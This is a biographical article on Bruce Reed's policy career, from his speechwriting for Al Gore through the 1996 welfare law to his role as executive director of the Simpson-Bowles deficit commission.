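# Bruce Reed's career, from Clinton's domestic policy chief to Biden's lead on AI

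## Education, speechwriting and the 1992 campaign

Bruce Reed (born 16 March 1960) is an American policy adviser who worked in the White House under three Democratic presidents, Bill Clinton, Barack Obama and Joe Biden. He helped write the 1996 welfare law, which ended open-ended federal cash aid to poor families, and he later led the Biden administration's work on artificial intelligence (AI). His main posts were:

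- 1985 to 1989: speechwriter to Al Gore, then a senator from Tennessee
- 1990 to 1991: policy director of the Democratic Leadership Council (DLC), a group of elected Democrats and policy staff that tried to move the party towards the centre
- 1991 to 1992: policy director, then deputy campaign manager for policy, in Clinton's first presidential campaign
- 1993 to 2001: domestic policy adviser in the Clinton White House, from December 1996 as director of the Domestic Policy Council (DPC), the office that coordinates domestic policy other than economic policy across federal agencies
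- 2000s: president of the DLC
- 2010: executive director of the Simpson-Bowles commission, which Obama set up to propose ways to cut the federal deficit
- 2011 to 2013: chief of staff to Vice President Biden
- from December 2013: president of the Broad Foundation, a philanthropy
- 2021 to 2025: White House deputy chief of staff under President Biden
- since 2025: work on AI and children with Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates media for families

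These were staff jobs that required neither election nor Senate confirmation. A White House aide runs no department and has no authority apart from the president's, so any influence Reed had came from access and drafting. Advisers can put off a policy disagreement for months, but a speech has a fixed date and someone has to produce a single text for the president to deliver. Reed recalled that disputes inside the Clinton administration often came to a head in the speechwriting office for this reason.

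Much of the detail on Reed's early career comes from two interviews he gave in 2004 to the Miller Center, a research institute at the University of Virginia, titled *Bruce Reed Oral History* and *Interview 2 with Bruce Reed* (2014). The interviews are frank and often funny, but they are one participant's memories, more than a decade later, of a candidate he greatly admired.

### Idaho, Princeton and Oxford

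Reed grew up in Coeur d'Alene, in northern Idaho, in a Democratic family in a heavily Republican state. His mother, Mary Lou Reed, had him knocking on doors and stuffing envelopes at an early age. He said this mostly taught him how to lose campaigns. She later entered the state senate and led the Democrats there when they held four seats and the Republicans held 31.

In 1980, as a second-year student at Princeton, Reed took a semester off to intern in the Washington office of Frank Church, a four-term senator from Idaho. Church lost his seat that year, and Reed promised himself that he would never return to Washington. He finished a degree in English in 1982 with a thesis on George Orwell and Charles Dickens as political writers, then spent two years at Lincoln College, Oxford, on a Rhodes scholarship and took a master's in English literature. He was torn between writing and politics, and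 speechwriting let him do both.

### Writing for Al Gore

Back in the United States, Reed tried to get a job at a news magazine during a slump in journalism but failed. He then wrote to a handful of rising Democrats, and only Gore replied. As a trial, Reed wrote a speech for an imaginary Mississippi Democratic Party dinner about what the party had to change to win again. He started in May 1985 as Gore's first speechwriter, and his job included finding new subjects and bringing in people who knew about them. Gore edited heavily and late. He would collect scraps of paper for days, then cut them into strips and arrange them, and the two men sometimes worked through the night before a speech.

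In 1987 Biden's presidential campaign, where Reed's friend Ron Klain worked, offered Reed a speechwriting job. Reed went to tell Gore, learned that Gore was thinking of running too, and put the offer on hold until Gore decided.

Gore was the last candidate to enter the race for the 1988 Democratic nomination. His staff planned three policy speeches, beginning at Georgetown University. The first, on foreign policy, urged Democrats to abandon "the politics of retreat, complacency, and doubt", and the press liked it. When the speeches on the economy and social policy came due, the staff found they had nothing to say. Reed blamed this partly on the late start and partly on the politics of the 1980s, when both parties had watched Ronald Reagan succeed on television and had come to care more about "message" than about what a president would do. He concluded that speeches would be better if someone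 developed the ideas first. He stayed another year in Gore's Senate office, then looked for a job in policy.

### The Democratic Leadership Council

Al From, a former director of the House Democratic caucus, founded the DLC in 1985, after Reagan's landslide re-election. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Minting New Democrats* describes how From gathered wealthy benefactors at private retreats and asked them for money. The group competed with the Democratic National Committee, the party's official organisation, and in 1989 it set up its own think tank, the Progressive Policy Institute. When Reed arrived in January 1990, the whole operation had about ten employees on the third floor of a bank building on Capitol Hill and a budget he guessed was a million dollars a year.

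In the Miller Center's *Al From Oral History*, From listed the group's principles: growth of the private economy, the values of ordinary voters, mutual responsibility, an outward-looking foreign policy and a less bureaucratic government. Mutual responsibility mattered most in domestic policy. It meant that government should offer people more opportunity and that those who took it owed something in return. For example, a young person might get help with college after a period of national service. From complained that the 1980 Democratic platform never used the word "responsibility".

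Many Democrats distrusted the Democratic Leadership Council (DLC), which they saw as white, Southern and conservative, and its donors did not reassure them. The unions had more specific objections, because their leaders disagreed with Al From's plans to reduce the deficit, reform job training and expand trade. Reed replied that the party had been losing and had started blaming the voters. He also thought the split was between governors, who had to balance a budget every year and work with Republicans, and Democrats in Congress, who did not. He said some members of Congress thought the DLC too conservative and others thought it too radical.

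As policy director, Reed collected programmes that states and cities had already tried and adapted them for national use. He also edited the DLC's magazine, the *Mainstream Democrat*, and spent his first year trying to change its name. He and his colleagues had decided that the DLC could not win a fight between moderates and liberals but might do better in one between new and old. With Clinton's help the magazine became the *New Democrat*, and "New Democrats" became the name for the whole movement. The change was partly about presentation, but Reed admitted that the argument still had "a deep ideological underpinning".

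Reed's first major drafting job was the New Orleans Declaration, a statement of principles with a short platform attached, for the DLC's convention in March 1990. He and Will Marshall, who ran the think tank, wrote many drafts and sent one to Clinton, then governor of Arkansas and about to become the DLC's chairman. Clinton called one morning and dictated for an hour what the education section should say. Reed thought it far better than what he and Marshall had written. From later claimed that almost every statement of philosophy in the declaration led to some action by the Clinton administration. As the DLC's founder, he had an interest in that view, but the declaration does set out the New Democrats' main themes more than a year before Clinton had a campaign.

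Over the next year the DLC set up chapters in about 30 states and sent Clinton to visit them. The speech he gave at these meetings became the basis of his run for president. At the group's conference in Cleveland in May 1991, he spoke for 20 minutes from notes of about 20 words. He startled the audience by saying, among other things, that people on welfare who could work should go to work.

### The New Covenant speech

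Clinton announced his candidacy in Little Rock on 3 October 1991. Reed had spent the week before arguing with Frank Greer, a media consultant, over rival drafts and how far the speech should push the party to change. The night before the announcement, Clinton set both drafts aside and started again, but he kept their themes. The Texas Observer (1992) cited a local reporter who counted 12 uses of "responsibility" and 10 of "opportunity" in the speech.

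Reed had meanwhile proposed that Clinton follow the announcement with three policy speeches at Georgetown. The series followed the Gore plan but reversed the order, because Clinton knew most about social policy and least about foreign affairs. The social policy speech came first and took its name from the "New Covenant", Clinton's phrase for a bargain between citizens and government. The consultants disliked the phrase because they found it too highbrow.

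Reed wrote the first draft in a hotel outside Pittsburgh, where he had gone to watch baseball. On Saturday 19 October he joined a conference call with half a dozen other advisers, who agreed that the draft needed a newsworthy proposal. Reed had been keeping a list of campaign ideas, including that nobody should stay on welfare for ever. "Welfare" meant the federal cash benefit paid mainly to single mothers, which had no general time limit. He suggested calling for an end to permanent welfare, and the others liked the idea.

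Reed did not yet have a policy to go with the line. On Sunday he walked down the hall and asked Marshall how to end permanent welfare, and Marshall pulled a paper off his desk. It was by David Ellwood, a Harvard poverty scholar known for arguing that work should pay better than welfare. Ellwood had sketched a pilot programme to test what would happen if benefits stopped after some period between 18 and 36 months. Reed and Marshall thought the idea was sound but too subtle for a campaign. Reed said they "couldn't find a way to dramatize 18 to 36 months", so they made it two years.

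The speech turned this experiment, which had allowed for a range of time limits, into a national pledge with a single two-year limit. People on welfare would get education, training and help finding a job for up to two years. After that, anyone able to work would have to do so, in a private job or, failing that, in community service. The two-year figure was chosen more for how it sounded than because of any research finding. The campaign debated whether to explain the plan at greater length and decided to leave the details for later.

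Ellwood, who later helped to draft Clinton's welfare bill, wrote in *The American Prospect* in 1996 that he had been flattered when Clinton cited his work. He still defended "two years and you work", but regretted that the public also heard "two years and you're off", which left out the job at the end. He blamed that version for encouraging plans that cut people off even when they were willing to work and could not find a job. Polling suggests that the difference mattered to voters. In a *U.S. News* survey of November 1993, 93 per cent favoured job training followed by a work requirement, while 22 per cent favoured a two-year limit with no return to the rolls.

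It is unclear who coined the speech's most famous phrase, "end welfare as we know it", though Reed often gets the credit. Jason DeParle writes in *American Dream* (2004) that later, when the slogan had proved its worth, "no one could say who had coined it". He traces the line through its versions. In the announcement speech, Clinton wanted people to move "off the welfare rolls and onto the work rolls". Reed tried "If you can work, you'll have to do so", and on the Saturday call he offered the "end to permanent welfare". The advisers swapped more lines, and the new draft Reed sent round on Sunday morning contained the phrase. Clinton delivered it on 23 October, promising to "put an end to welfare as we know it".

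Reed's own account fits this. He claimed credit for the "permanent welfare" idea but said only that "we decided" on the final wording. DeParle, a *New York Times* reporter, may well have relied on Reed for parts of the story, so the two accounts may not be fully independent, but neither makes Reed the sole author. Earlier writers, such as Fowler and Bersharov in *The end of welfare as we know it?* (1993), treated the promise simply as Clinton's. *Finest Work Song* (1992), a student column in The Daily Pennsylvanian, quoted Clinton as saying that welfare recipients would "like to end the welfare system as we know it." Reed supplied the idea and put the phrase into circulation, and he may have written it.

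His memory of how the speech was received is less reliable. He told the Miller Center that it "did take the political world by storm" and that nobody in the campaign pushed back. According to DeParle, *The New York Times* did not cover it and *The Washington Post* led with the New Covenant instead. Clinton immediately had second thoughts, fearing that opponents would compare him to David Duke, a former Klansman who was also attacking welfare that autumn.

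The slogan did well in the campaign's own research. The pollster Stan Greenberg found that three-quarters of the New Hampshire voters he questioned were impressed by Clinton's position on welfare, while only a quarter cared that Clinton had been a Rhodes scholar. Black voters in a North Carolina focus group supported welfare cuts as long as they sensed an equal commitment to education and jobs. The slogan appealed to voters partly because it was vague. Liberals could read it as a promise to improve the welfare system and conservatives as a promise to dismantle it, as an article from the Welfare Reform Academy (1995) pointed out.

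### The 1992 campaign

Reed joined the campaign payroll in December 1991. Much of his work was turning Clinton's reading and conversation into documents. At about 11:30 the night before the second Georgetown speech, on the economy, Clinton threw out the order of Reed's draft and listed the 15 or 20 ideas he wanted. Reed finished rewriting at six in the morning. Clinton read and approved the new draft, then took from his briefcase a stack of about 50 memos with more ideas to add.

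Reed wrote a campaign booklet for the New Hampshire primary, which the campaign shortened and mailed to the state's voters. He believed its detail helped Clinton survive the stories about his avoidance of the Vietnam draft and about Gennifer Flowers, who said she had had an affair with Clinton. Reed's reputation for policy mattered little while those stories ran, and he said his phone stopped ringing until the primaries were over.

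The campaign's main policy document, *Putting People First*, came out in June 1992, after Reed, the consultants and two informal advisers had each written a different version. The campaign's health specialists thought that insuring everyone would be very expensive, while the business consultant Ira Magaziner thought it would save money. Reed, on a pay phone in a hospital where his wife was a patient, proposed that they assume health care would pay for itself. He later admitted that this took it out of the budget and made the other figures add up. Once in office, they found that it was very expensive, which Reed counted among the reasons the health plan failed.

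When Clinton was considering Gore for vice president, Reed thought it improper to lobby for a former employer, but he assured the people vetting candidates that the two men would get on. After Clinton chose Gore, Reed stayed up all night writing both men's speeches. In the autumn he travelled on the campaign plane and took the free-trade side in a long dispute over the North American Free Trade Agreement. Clinton endorsed the agreement in a speech in North Carolina.

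Welfare caused little trouble in the primaries but met resistance that summer over the party platform, which delegates adopt at the national convention. Reed was handling the platform committee for the campaign, and From had a prominent part in the drafting, according to LittleSis' *Al From*, an entry in a database of political connections. They wanted the platform to include Clinton's welfare language because they believed it should match the nominee's programme. The staff of David Dinkins, the mayor of New York, where the convention would be held, objected. Reed remembered the fight as bitter and said his side won it before the delegates arrived. His account in the Miller Center's public transcript does not include an explanation of what Dinkins's staff wanted instead, and several paragraphs that follow it are missing. Reed already doubted that the party's institutions had any interest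 in changing welfare, and he assumed a bill could not pass with Democratic votes alone.

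## The Clinton White House, 1993 to 2001

### Rank and the missing money

Reed hoped to run domestic policy for the new president. Around New Year 1993 he read in *The New York Times* that he would be a deputy instead. Carol Rasco, who had worked for Clinton in Arkansas, got the top job, and Reed and William Galston, a political philosopher, became her deputies. The two men took turns picking issues. Reed chose welfare, crime and political reform, while Galston chose education and national service. Reed admitted to the Miller Center that he had wanted the best job he could get, but he had also feared that no New Democrat would be among the top White House aides.

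Reed lost his first big fight, over money for welfare reform, in a decision made without him. Clinton was to announce a five-year economic plan on 17 February 1993, and the plan still included the money going into the final weekend. When Reed picked up the finished copy, the money was gone. He had "a shouting match of sorts" with Alice Rivlin, the deputy budget director. He later concluded that Lloyd Bentsen, the Treasury secretary, had recommended the cut, Rivlin had supported it and Clinton had accepted their judgment. They reasoned that Republicans also wanted welfare reform and would help pay for it later, but Republicans expected it to save money.

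Reed remembered the sum as about $3 billion a year. Training, child care and subsidised jobs cost more at first than sending benefit cheques, and under the budget rules of the time any new proposal outside the February plan needed matching spending cuts or tax increases. David Ellwood, the Harvard scholar behind the time-limit idea, had by then joined the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), and his account supports Reed's. He wrote in The American Prospect that several billion dollars disappeared from the budget days before it went to the printer. The change was barely noticeable in a $1.4 trillion budget, but he thought keeping the money would have forced the administration to produce a bill by late spring 1993.

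Reed blamed his junior rank for his absence from the economic meetings, but Rasco, who outranked him, was not there either. Some New Democrats did not object to putting the deficit first. In the Miller Center's *William Galston Oral History*, Galston said he sympathised with the deficit-cutters even though he knew they would delay much of what he wanted to do. Reed doubted that a welfare bill would have got very far even with the money, because the Democrats who ran Congress did not want one.

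### The working group

A committee was set up to turn Clinton's promise into a bill. The Clinton Library's *Bruce Reed*, a guide to his welfare files, gives its full name as the White House Working Group on Welfare Reform, Family Support, and Independence. It had 32 members from eight agencies. Reed chaired it with Ellwood and Mary Jo Bane, both assistant secretaries at HHS. It formally started in June 1993, and Reed expected a bill by the autumn.

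Reed came to think that the group reflected the Democratic Party's divisions too closely. By his account, Ellwood had grown nervous about time limits and wanted to try them in a couple of states first, while the White House wanted to apply them nationwide, as the president had promised. *The New York Times* kept reporting the members' disagreements. Ellwood remembered fighting instead for a job for everyone who reached the two-year limit and could not find one. That was a large undertaking, because more than two-thirds of the people on the rolls had already received welfare for over two years in total. The president of the main public employees' union told the chairs that they seemed to want more people in public jobs than his union had members.

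The chairs decided to start with about a third of cases and add the rest later. To fund the plan, they considered a gambling tax and a cut in Social Security for elderly men with second wives, but settled on a collection of smaller cuts that Reed called "the least of the available evils". To speed up the work, he had written into the 1994 State of the Union address a promise to send Congress a bill "this spring". The administration delivered it on 21 June, in what Reed recalled as the last hour of spring.

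House Democratic leaders had pleaded with Clinton not to send them the welfare bill. Robert Matsui, whose subcommittee would handle it, told Ellwood at a hearing that taking it up in an election year would be political suicide. Ellwood recalled more goodwill than Reed did, including support from the chairmen of both main committees, but he agreed that the administration did little to push the bill while its health and crime bills were in trouble. Congress never voted on the welfare bill.

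### The 1994 crime law

Reed had more success with crime. Clinton had promised in 1992 to add 100,000 police officers and pay for them by cutting the same number of federal jobs. Reed had suggested linking the two numbers. After Clinton took office, Reed spent months trying to persuade Attorney General Janet Reno to accept the police figure, which she at first thought was made up. In August 1993, just before Clinton announced the outline of a crime bill, she was still outside the Oval Office arguing against a firm number. By then the budget office had agreed to pay for only 50,000 officers.

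Reed and his colleagues had negotiated that outline with the staff of Joe Biden, who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, and of Jack Brooks, his House counterpart, who opposed any gun control. Then a run of widely reported murders alarmed the Senate. In November it voted 95 to 4 for a $30 billion package that included all 100,000 police officers, more prisons, prevention programmes and a ban on assault weapons. The federal job cuts would cover the cost.

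Reed wanted Clinton to endorse the Senate crime bill at once and press the House to pass it. Clinton's congressional advisers replied that the House needed time to write its own. The House used that time to add social spending, including midnight basketball leagues. The National Rifle Association, which wanted to defeat the bill's gun ban, ran advertisements attacking the leagues. In August 1994 the House leadership lost a procedural vote by 15 votes, and Clinton spent eight days campaigning to revive the bill. Leon Panetta, his chief of staff, made enough changes to win over some moderate Republicans, and Clinton signed the law on 13 September. Reed considered it essentially the same bill that the Senate had passed almost unanimously nine months earlier, and he blamed the White House for the delay. Critics later focused on the law's prisons and longer sentences, and in 2015 Clinton himself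 said it had made over-imprisonment worse.

### Vetoes and the "madman theory"

In November 1994 Republicans won both houses of Congress. This ended the White House argument over whether welfare should be a priority, since it was one of the few subjects on which Clinton and the new majority might agree. Reed and his colleagues looked for divisions among Republicans that they could use. Some moderate Republican senators disliked the harsher proposals, such as cutting off unmarried teenage mothers, and Republican governors disliked any instructions from Washington.

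To please the governors, House Republicans proposed a block grant, a fixed sum that each state could spend largely as it chose, with few work requirements. The White House called the bill "weak on work", a charge Republicans were not used to hearing from a Democrat. When Republicans toughened the requirements, the White House attacked them for being tough on children. Reed remembered this as one of the few enjoyable parts of early 1995. But Ellwood, who had left the government, pointed out that the new work requirements were almost impossible to meet and that the money for meeting them kept shrinking.

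That September Clinton endorsed a milder Senate bill, which had more money for child care. The Senate passed it 87 to 12. The endorsement deeply disappointed Ellwood, because the bill still ended the national entitlement to cash aid and he expected it to increase child poverty.

Republicans then put a version of the welfare bill into their budget, which Clinton vetoed in December 1995. Panetta said on television that Clinton would have vetoed the welfare part on its own, so Republicans sent it to him separately, and he vetoed it on 9 January 1996.

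Panetta had given away information that Reed wanted to keep from Republicans. A few times a week, Reed met allies from the White House and HHS in his office, where they developed their "madman theory". They believed that many Republicans, especially Bob Dole, the Senate leader and a presidential candidate, wanted Clinton to veto welfare reform so that they could campaign on it. If the White House listed its minimum terms, Dole's allies would know exactly how to write a bill that fell short of them. Reed's group therefore objected to many provisions but never said what Clinton would accept. They did not know for certain anyway, because Clinton had not decided.

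### Executive action and Dick Morris

With few bills to sign, the White House turned to executive action, the steps a president can take without a new law. Reed dated the shift to a March 1995 order to make federal employees pay the child support they owed, though Clinton had signed it on 27 February. About a dozen measures on welfare and child support followed over the next 18 months, including one requiring teenage mothers on welfare to stay in school. HHS could also waive federal rules for states that wanted to experiment. Reed counted some 80 welfare waivers in Clinton's first term, more than under all previous presidents combined.

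Much of the drive came from Dick Morris, a political consultant who had worked for Republicans and whom Clinton secretly brought in after the 1994 defeat. Reed told the Miller Center that staff joked about two governments, the official one under Panetta and a secret one under Morris. Reed became the liaison between them. In 1995 he also received the rank he had wanted two years earlier, assistant to the president, and the task of preparing a second-term agenda. The Clinton Library, however, lists him as a deputy assistant until 1997.

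Panetta wanted someone to check Morris's ideas before they reached the departments. Morris came once a week with proposals he had tested in polls. Reed judged half of them hopeless and another quarter too difficult. He soon found it more useful to supply ideas himself, which Morris would poll and take to Clinton. If a department objected, Reed could warn that Morris had other ideas it would like much less. Reed thought this arrangement "extraordinarily effective", but also that Morris's presence made everything Clinton did look like opportunism, including policies Clinton had supported since 1992.

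Reed believed the executive actions put pressure on Congress because they threatened to leave Republicans without credit for a popular change. The largest was a promise in May 1996 to approve Wisconsin's plan for statewide time limits and work requirements. Reed and Don Baer, a fellow aide, thought of it on a Friday and had until Clinton's Saturday radio address to persuade HHS. Republicans had then tied welfare to a block grant for Medicaid, the health programme for poor people, which Clinton was certain to reject. In June about 75 House Republicans asked their leaders to drop the Medicaid plan and send Clinton a welfare bill.

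Reed quoted a Republican aide as evidence that the strategy had worked. The aide said that if Clinton was going to reform welfare anyway, "we might as well be part of it". Reed also said that the House members were afraid to face voters without having enacted anything from their 1994 manifesto. That fear alone could explain their letter, though the executive actions must have made them more afraid.

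Reed had little to do with most of the other major laws of 1996. In a 2004 interview, he said he had not worked on the telecommunications law, which contained Section 230, the legal shield for online platforms.

### The Cabinet Room, 31 July 1996

Throughout July, Clinton phoned Reed with objections to the bill that he had heard at fundraising dinners or received on his private fax machine. Most of Clinton's staff assumed he would sign it because it was good politics. When the head of legislative affairs asked for a show of hands, three people thought Clinton should sign and everyone thought he would.

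House and Senate negotiators finished the bill at the end of the month, and Democrats wanted to know Clinton's position before they voted. He met with advisers in the Cabinet Room, where Ken Apfel, a budget official, explained the bill and Donna Shalala, the secretary of health and human services, argued against it. Most of the Cabinet members there also opposed it, as did Harold Ickes, the deputy chief of staff. Reed remembered Mickey Kantor, the commerce secretary, as the only exception in the Cabinet. After about half an hour, Clinton asked Reed to make the case for the bill.

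Reed replied that the welfare provisions were better than they could have hoped, with more money for work and child care, and that the child support measures alone justified signing the bill. He argued that the cuts in benefits for immigrants were so harsh that Congress would have to reverse them. Above all, he said, they had promised to end welfare as we know it and could not assume they would get another chance. Clinton agreed that it was a good welfare bill, but thought it came wrapped in a "sack of shit", as Reed recalled the phrase. Reed also told Harold Ickes that Ickes's father, also named Harold, had lost a similar argument about work relief under Franklin Roosevelt.

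Baer and John Hilley, the legislative affairs director, supported Reed, but the meeting ended without a decision. Clinton then called a smaller group into the Oval Office, where Panetta argued against the bill and Reed argued for it again. Panetta was the son of immigrants and had written some of the food stamp rules that the bill would repeal. Clinton pressed Vice President Gore to break the tie. Gore said the cuts would hurt immigrants, who could not speak up for themselves, but that the chance to fix welfare mattered more. After about half an hour Clinton said, "Let's do it, I'll sign it." Reed and Baer had already drafted the announcement because they thought only the last paragraph depended on the decision.

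The details of both meetings come from Reed, the bill's main advocate in them, and he got one important point wrong. He repeatedly said the cuts fell on "illegal immigrants", but they fell mainly on immigrants who were in the country lawfully, as the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Last Year's Reconciliation Law Is Even More Extreme Than the 1996 Law* (2026) shows. Illegal immigrants were already ineligible for most of the programmes. Reed's prediction about the cuts was partly right, since by his estimate Congress reversed about half of them in 1997 and some more a year later.

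### What the welfare law did

Clinton signed the law on 22 August 1996. It abolished Aid to Families with Dependent Children, the federal cash benefit that dated from 1935, and created Temporary Assistance for Needy Families. Each state received a fixed grant and had to move recipients into work. States could generally use federal money to support a family for no more than five years in total. In Brookings' *Building the American Welfare State*, Ron Haskins, who had worked on the bill for House Republicans, called the law and its related provisions the most fundamental change in American social policy since the Social Security Act. The law left out an essential part of Clinton's 1991 promise, a guaranteed job for people who reached the limit.

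Several officials resigned in protest, including Reed's former co-chair Bane and Peter Edelman, another assistant secretary at HHS. Shortly before the law passed, Ellwood had written that he hoped Congress would pass nothing. He calculated that Arkansas would receive less than $12 a week in federal money for each poor child, to cover cash aid, training and child care combined. He argued that states in that position would find it easier to cut people off than to find them work.

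In 2004 Reed said that "everything has turned out better than we could have hoped". He said that welfare recipients had gone to work faster than anyone expected and that child poverty had dropped by a third. The official child poverty rate fell by about a fifth between 1996 and 2000, from 20.5 per cent to 16.2 per cent. The fall is closer to Reed's figure if measured from the 1993 peak of 22.7 per cent, but about a third of that decline came before the 1996 welfare law. The rate had begun to rise again by the time he spoke.

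More single mothers did go to work, but the trend had several causes. Bruce Meyer and Dan Rosenbaum's *Welfare, the Earned Income Tax Credit, and the Labor Supply of Single Mothers* (2001) attributed more than 60 per cent of the rise between 1984 and 1996 to tax changes, chiefly a credit for low-paid workers. Clinton had expanded that credit in his first budget. Reed also counted it as a success that the welfare rolls did not grow in the 2001 recession. A critic could see this as a sign that the programme was failing to reach people who had lost their jobs.

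Researchers still disagree about the poorest families. Kathryn Edin and Luke Shaefer, in *$2.00 a Day* (2015), estimated that about 1.5 million households were living on less than $2 in cash per person per day in 2011, more than twice as many as in 1996. *The Use and Misuse of Income Data and Extreme Poverty in the United States* (Meyer and colleagues, 2019) compared survey answers with tax and benefit records, and found that over 90 per cent of the households that looked this poor were not, once unreported earnings, benefits in kind and savings were counted. Ellwood's fear of a general rise in child poverty did not come true in the boom years, but his warning about families with neither welfare nor work is harder to dismiss.

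The law's thirtieth anniversary in August 2026 brought complaints from the libertarian Cato Institute and the anti-poverty group CLASP. Cato's *How States Dodge Welfare Reform's Spending Constraints* (Turman, 2026) argued that states avoid the limits of the fixed grants by shifting people and costs to programmes whose federal funding is still open-ended. CLASP's *Thirty Years of PRWORA* (2026) traced today's benefit rules to racist and sexist assumptions that Black mothers claimed welfare to avoid working.

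### Directing the Domestic Policy Council

Reed succeeded Rasco as the council's director in December 1996 and stayed until the administration ended. The job was narrower than under earlier presidents because Clinton had created a separate council for economic policy in 1993. Reed thought the division worked well, but he could not run the domestic Cabinet the way his counterpart ran the economic team. The economic officials worked on the same problems, while the agriculture secretary and the attorney general had almost nothing to discuss. When Reed brought the domestic secretaries together, they told one another how to do their jobs.

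Welfare remained a large part of his work. The administration set up a nonprofit to encourage companies to hire people leaving welfare and asked Congress for more money for the same purpose.

Tobacco was another major part of Reed's work. In June 1997 the cigarette companies and a group of state attorneys general agreed on a $368.5 billion settlement that needed approval from Congress, and Clinton asked Reed and Shalala to lead a review of it. In September Clinton called for tougher terms, including penalties if teenage smoking did not fall. Reed and his deputy Elena Kagan, now a Supreme Court justice, worked on the legislation, but the bill died in the Senate in June 1998.

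The council worked on Clinton's 1998 proposal to help school districts hire 100,000 teachers and reduce classes in the first three grades to an average of 18 pupils. Like the earlier police promise, the proposal combined a memorable round number with federal grants for local hiring. Congress provided an initial $1.2 billion that October.

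## Party strategy, deficits and technology, 2001 to 2020

### Back at the DLC

Reed returned to the DLC in January 2001 and was its president for most of the decade. By January 2010, WNYC, a New York radio station, was introducing him as the DLC's chief executive. With a Republican in the White House, he spent much of his time arguing about how Democrats could win again. In WBUR's *The Democrats Speak* (2006), he said the party should not let President Bush "win the debate on terror".

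His longest contribution to that argument was *The Plan: Big Ideas for America* (2006), a book he wrote with Rahm Emanuel, another former Clinton aide, who was then running the Democrats' campaign to win the House. They divided Washington into wonks, who care about policy, and hacks, who care about winning, and complained that the hacks had taken over. They also disagreed with George Lakoff, a linguist popular with Democrats, who blamed the party's defeats on conservatives' skill at framing issues. Reed and Emanuel argued that Democrats had not worked out what they wanted to say, much the same lesson Reed had drawn from Gore's 1988 campaign.

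Their proposals included:

- national service for all young people
- access to college for everyone
- a retirement savings account for every worker
- health insurance for all children
- a simpler, more progressive tax system
- more hybrid cars and alternative energy

The CBS columnist Lynch pointed out in *It's The Ideas, Stupid!* that many of these were old DLC ideas. She found the book funny and many of its ideas fresh, but thought it gave too little detail on how to pay for them. She recalled that in 1994 Clinton's own officials had attacked the Republican manifesto as a list of unfunded "goodies".

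In a friendly review in The American Prospect, E. J. Dionne made a deeper criticism. Reed and Emanuel had written that the economic compact they grew up with was "largely gone", yet offered moderate policies that no Democrat would lose an election by supporting. Dionne thought that globalisation and rising inequality called for something more daring.

### The Simpson-Bowles commission

In the 2008 primaries, Reed helped Hillary Clinton against Barack Obama. According to *The Washington Post*, he gave her the debate line "change you can Xerox", which mocked Obama's slogan and his borrowing of another politician's words. Two years later, the Obama White House hired Reed as executive director of the Simpson-Bowles commission.

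The federal deficit was then over $1 trillion a year. Congress had rejected a bill to set up a deficit commission, as Brookings' *Ten Leadership Lessons from Simpson-Bowles* recounts, so Obama created one by executive order on 18 February 2010. The co-chairs were Erskine Bowles, a former chief of staff to Clinton, and Alan Simpson, a retired Republican senator from Wyoming. Obama asked the 18 members to balance the budget by 2015, not counting interest payments, and to improve the longer-term outlook. If 14 of them agreed on a plan, it would go to Congress for a vote.

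Reed ran the commission's staff, and the Broad Foundation (2013), his later employer, described him as the lead author of the final report. Mike Crapo, a Republican senator from Idaho who sat on the commission, remembered that Reed would work out the analysis and figures for a member's idea even if he would not have supported it himself.

The National Commission on Fiscal Responsibility and Reform's *The Moment of Truth* (2010) proposed to reduce deficits by almost $3.9 trillion between 2012 and 2020:

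| Source of savings | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Discretionary spending, which Congress sets each year | 1,661 |
| Mandatory programmes, such as Medicare and farm subsidies | 556 |
| Tax reform | 785 |
| Other revenue | 210 |
| Lower interest payments | 673 |
| Total | 3,885 |

Excluding interest, the plan proposed a little over two dollars of spending cuts for each dollar of new revenue. Discretionary spending would return to its inflation-adjusted 2008 level in 2013 and then grow at half the rate of inflation. Until 2015, security and domestic programmes would take equal percentage cuts. The government would also shed 200,000 workers, a tenth of its civilian workforce, by hiring two people for every three who left.

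The commission's tax plan would abolish or shrink nearly all deductions, credits and exemptions, which cost the Treasury about $1.1 trillion a year. Most of the money raised would pay for lower tax rates and the rest would reduce the deficit. In the commission's worked example, three income tax rates of 12, 22 and 28 per cent replaced the existing six, and investors paid the same rates on capital gains as on wages. The plan would also raise the petrol tax by 15 cents a gallon.

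The commission kept Social Security, the public pension, out of the $3.9 trillion. It proposed raising the full retirement age to 68 by about 2050 and 69 by about 2075, collecting payroll tax on more of high earners' wages, and slowing the growth of benefits for middle- and high-income people. Low-paid workers with full careers would get a new minimum benefit above the poverty line.

PBS NewsHour's *Debt Commission Fails to Send Plan to Congress* (2010) reported that eleven members voted for the plan on 3 December 2010, three short of the number needed. The seven opponents ranged from Paul Ryan, a conservative Republican, to Jan Schakowsky, a liberal Democrat. The report's "Becerra Rule", that nobody should shoot down an idea without offering a better one, was named after another opponent, Xavier Becerra. Obama never endorsed the whole plan. In March 2012 Jim Cooper, a Democrat, and a Republican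 colleague brought a budget modelled on the plan to the House floor, where members rejected it by 382 votes to 38.

### The argument over austerity

Robert Kuttner, co-founder of The American Prospect, called the commission one of Obama's worst blunders. He argued that the turn to deficit reduction came long before the economy had recovered and was a major reason Democrats lost 63 House seats in November 2010. The timing weakens the second claim as a criticism of the plan itself, because the co-chairs released their draft on 10 November, after the election.

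The economic objection is stronger. SourceWatch's *Simpson-Bowles Commission*, an entry in a wiki run by a liberal advocacy group, cites an estimate by the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to the unions, that the plan would have left the country with 1.4 million fewer jobs in 2013 and 1.9 million fewer in 2014. The commissioners had promised to start gradually to protect the recovery, and they scheduled only $52 billion of savings for 2012. But they scheduled three times as much for 2013, when unemployment averaged more than 7 per cent.

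Defenders of the commission thought its majority vote mattered more than the three votes it lacked. In *Debt Commission Rises to the Occasion*, Will Marshall (2010) argued that a bipartisan majority had produced the basic template for any credible attempt to restore the country's finances. William Galston also found the vote encouraging in *Around the Halls* (Galston, Rauch and colleagues). Neither man was a detached observer, since Marshall had drafted the New Orleans Declaration with Reed and Galston had been Reed's fellow deputy in 1993.

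The dispute over Social Security was partly about what to compare the commission's plan with. The commission estimated that under its plan a typical middle-income retiree in 2050 would receive about 9 per cent less than existing law promised. But the trust fund was due to run out in 2037, after which the programme could pay only about 78 per cent of promised benefits. Compared with that reduced amount, the same retiree would get 16 per cent more. Critics could answer that the plan was a cut if Congress raised taxes enough to pay all promised benefits.

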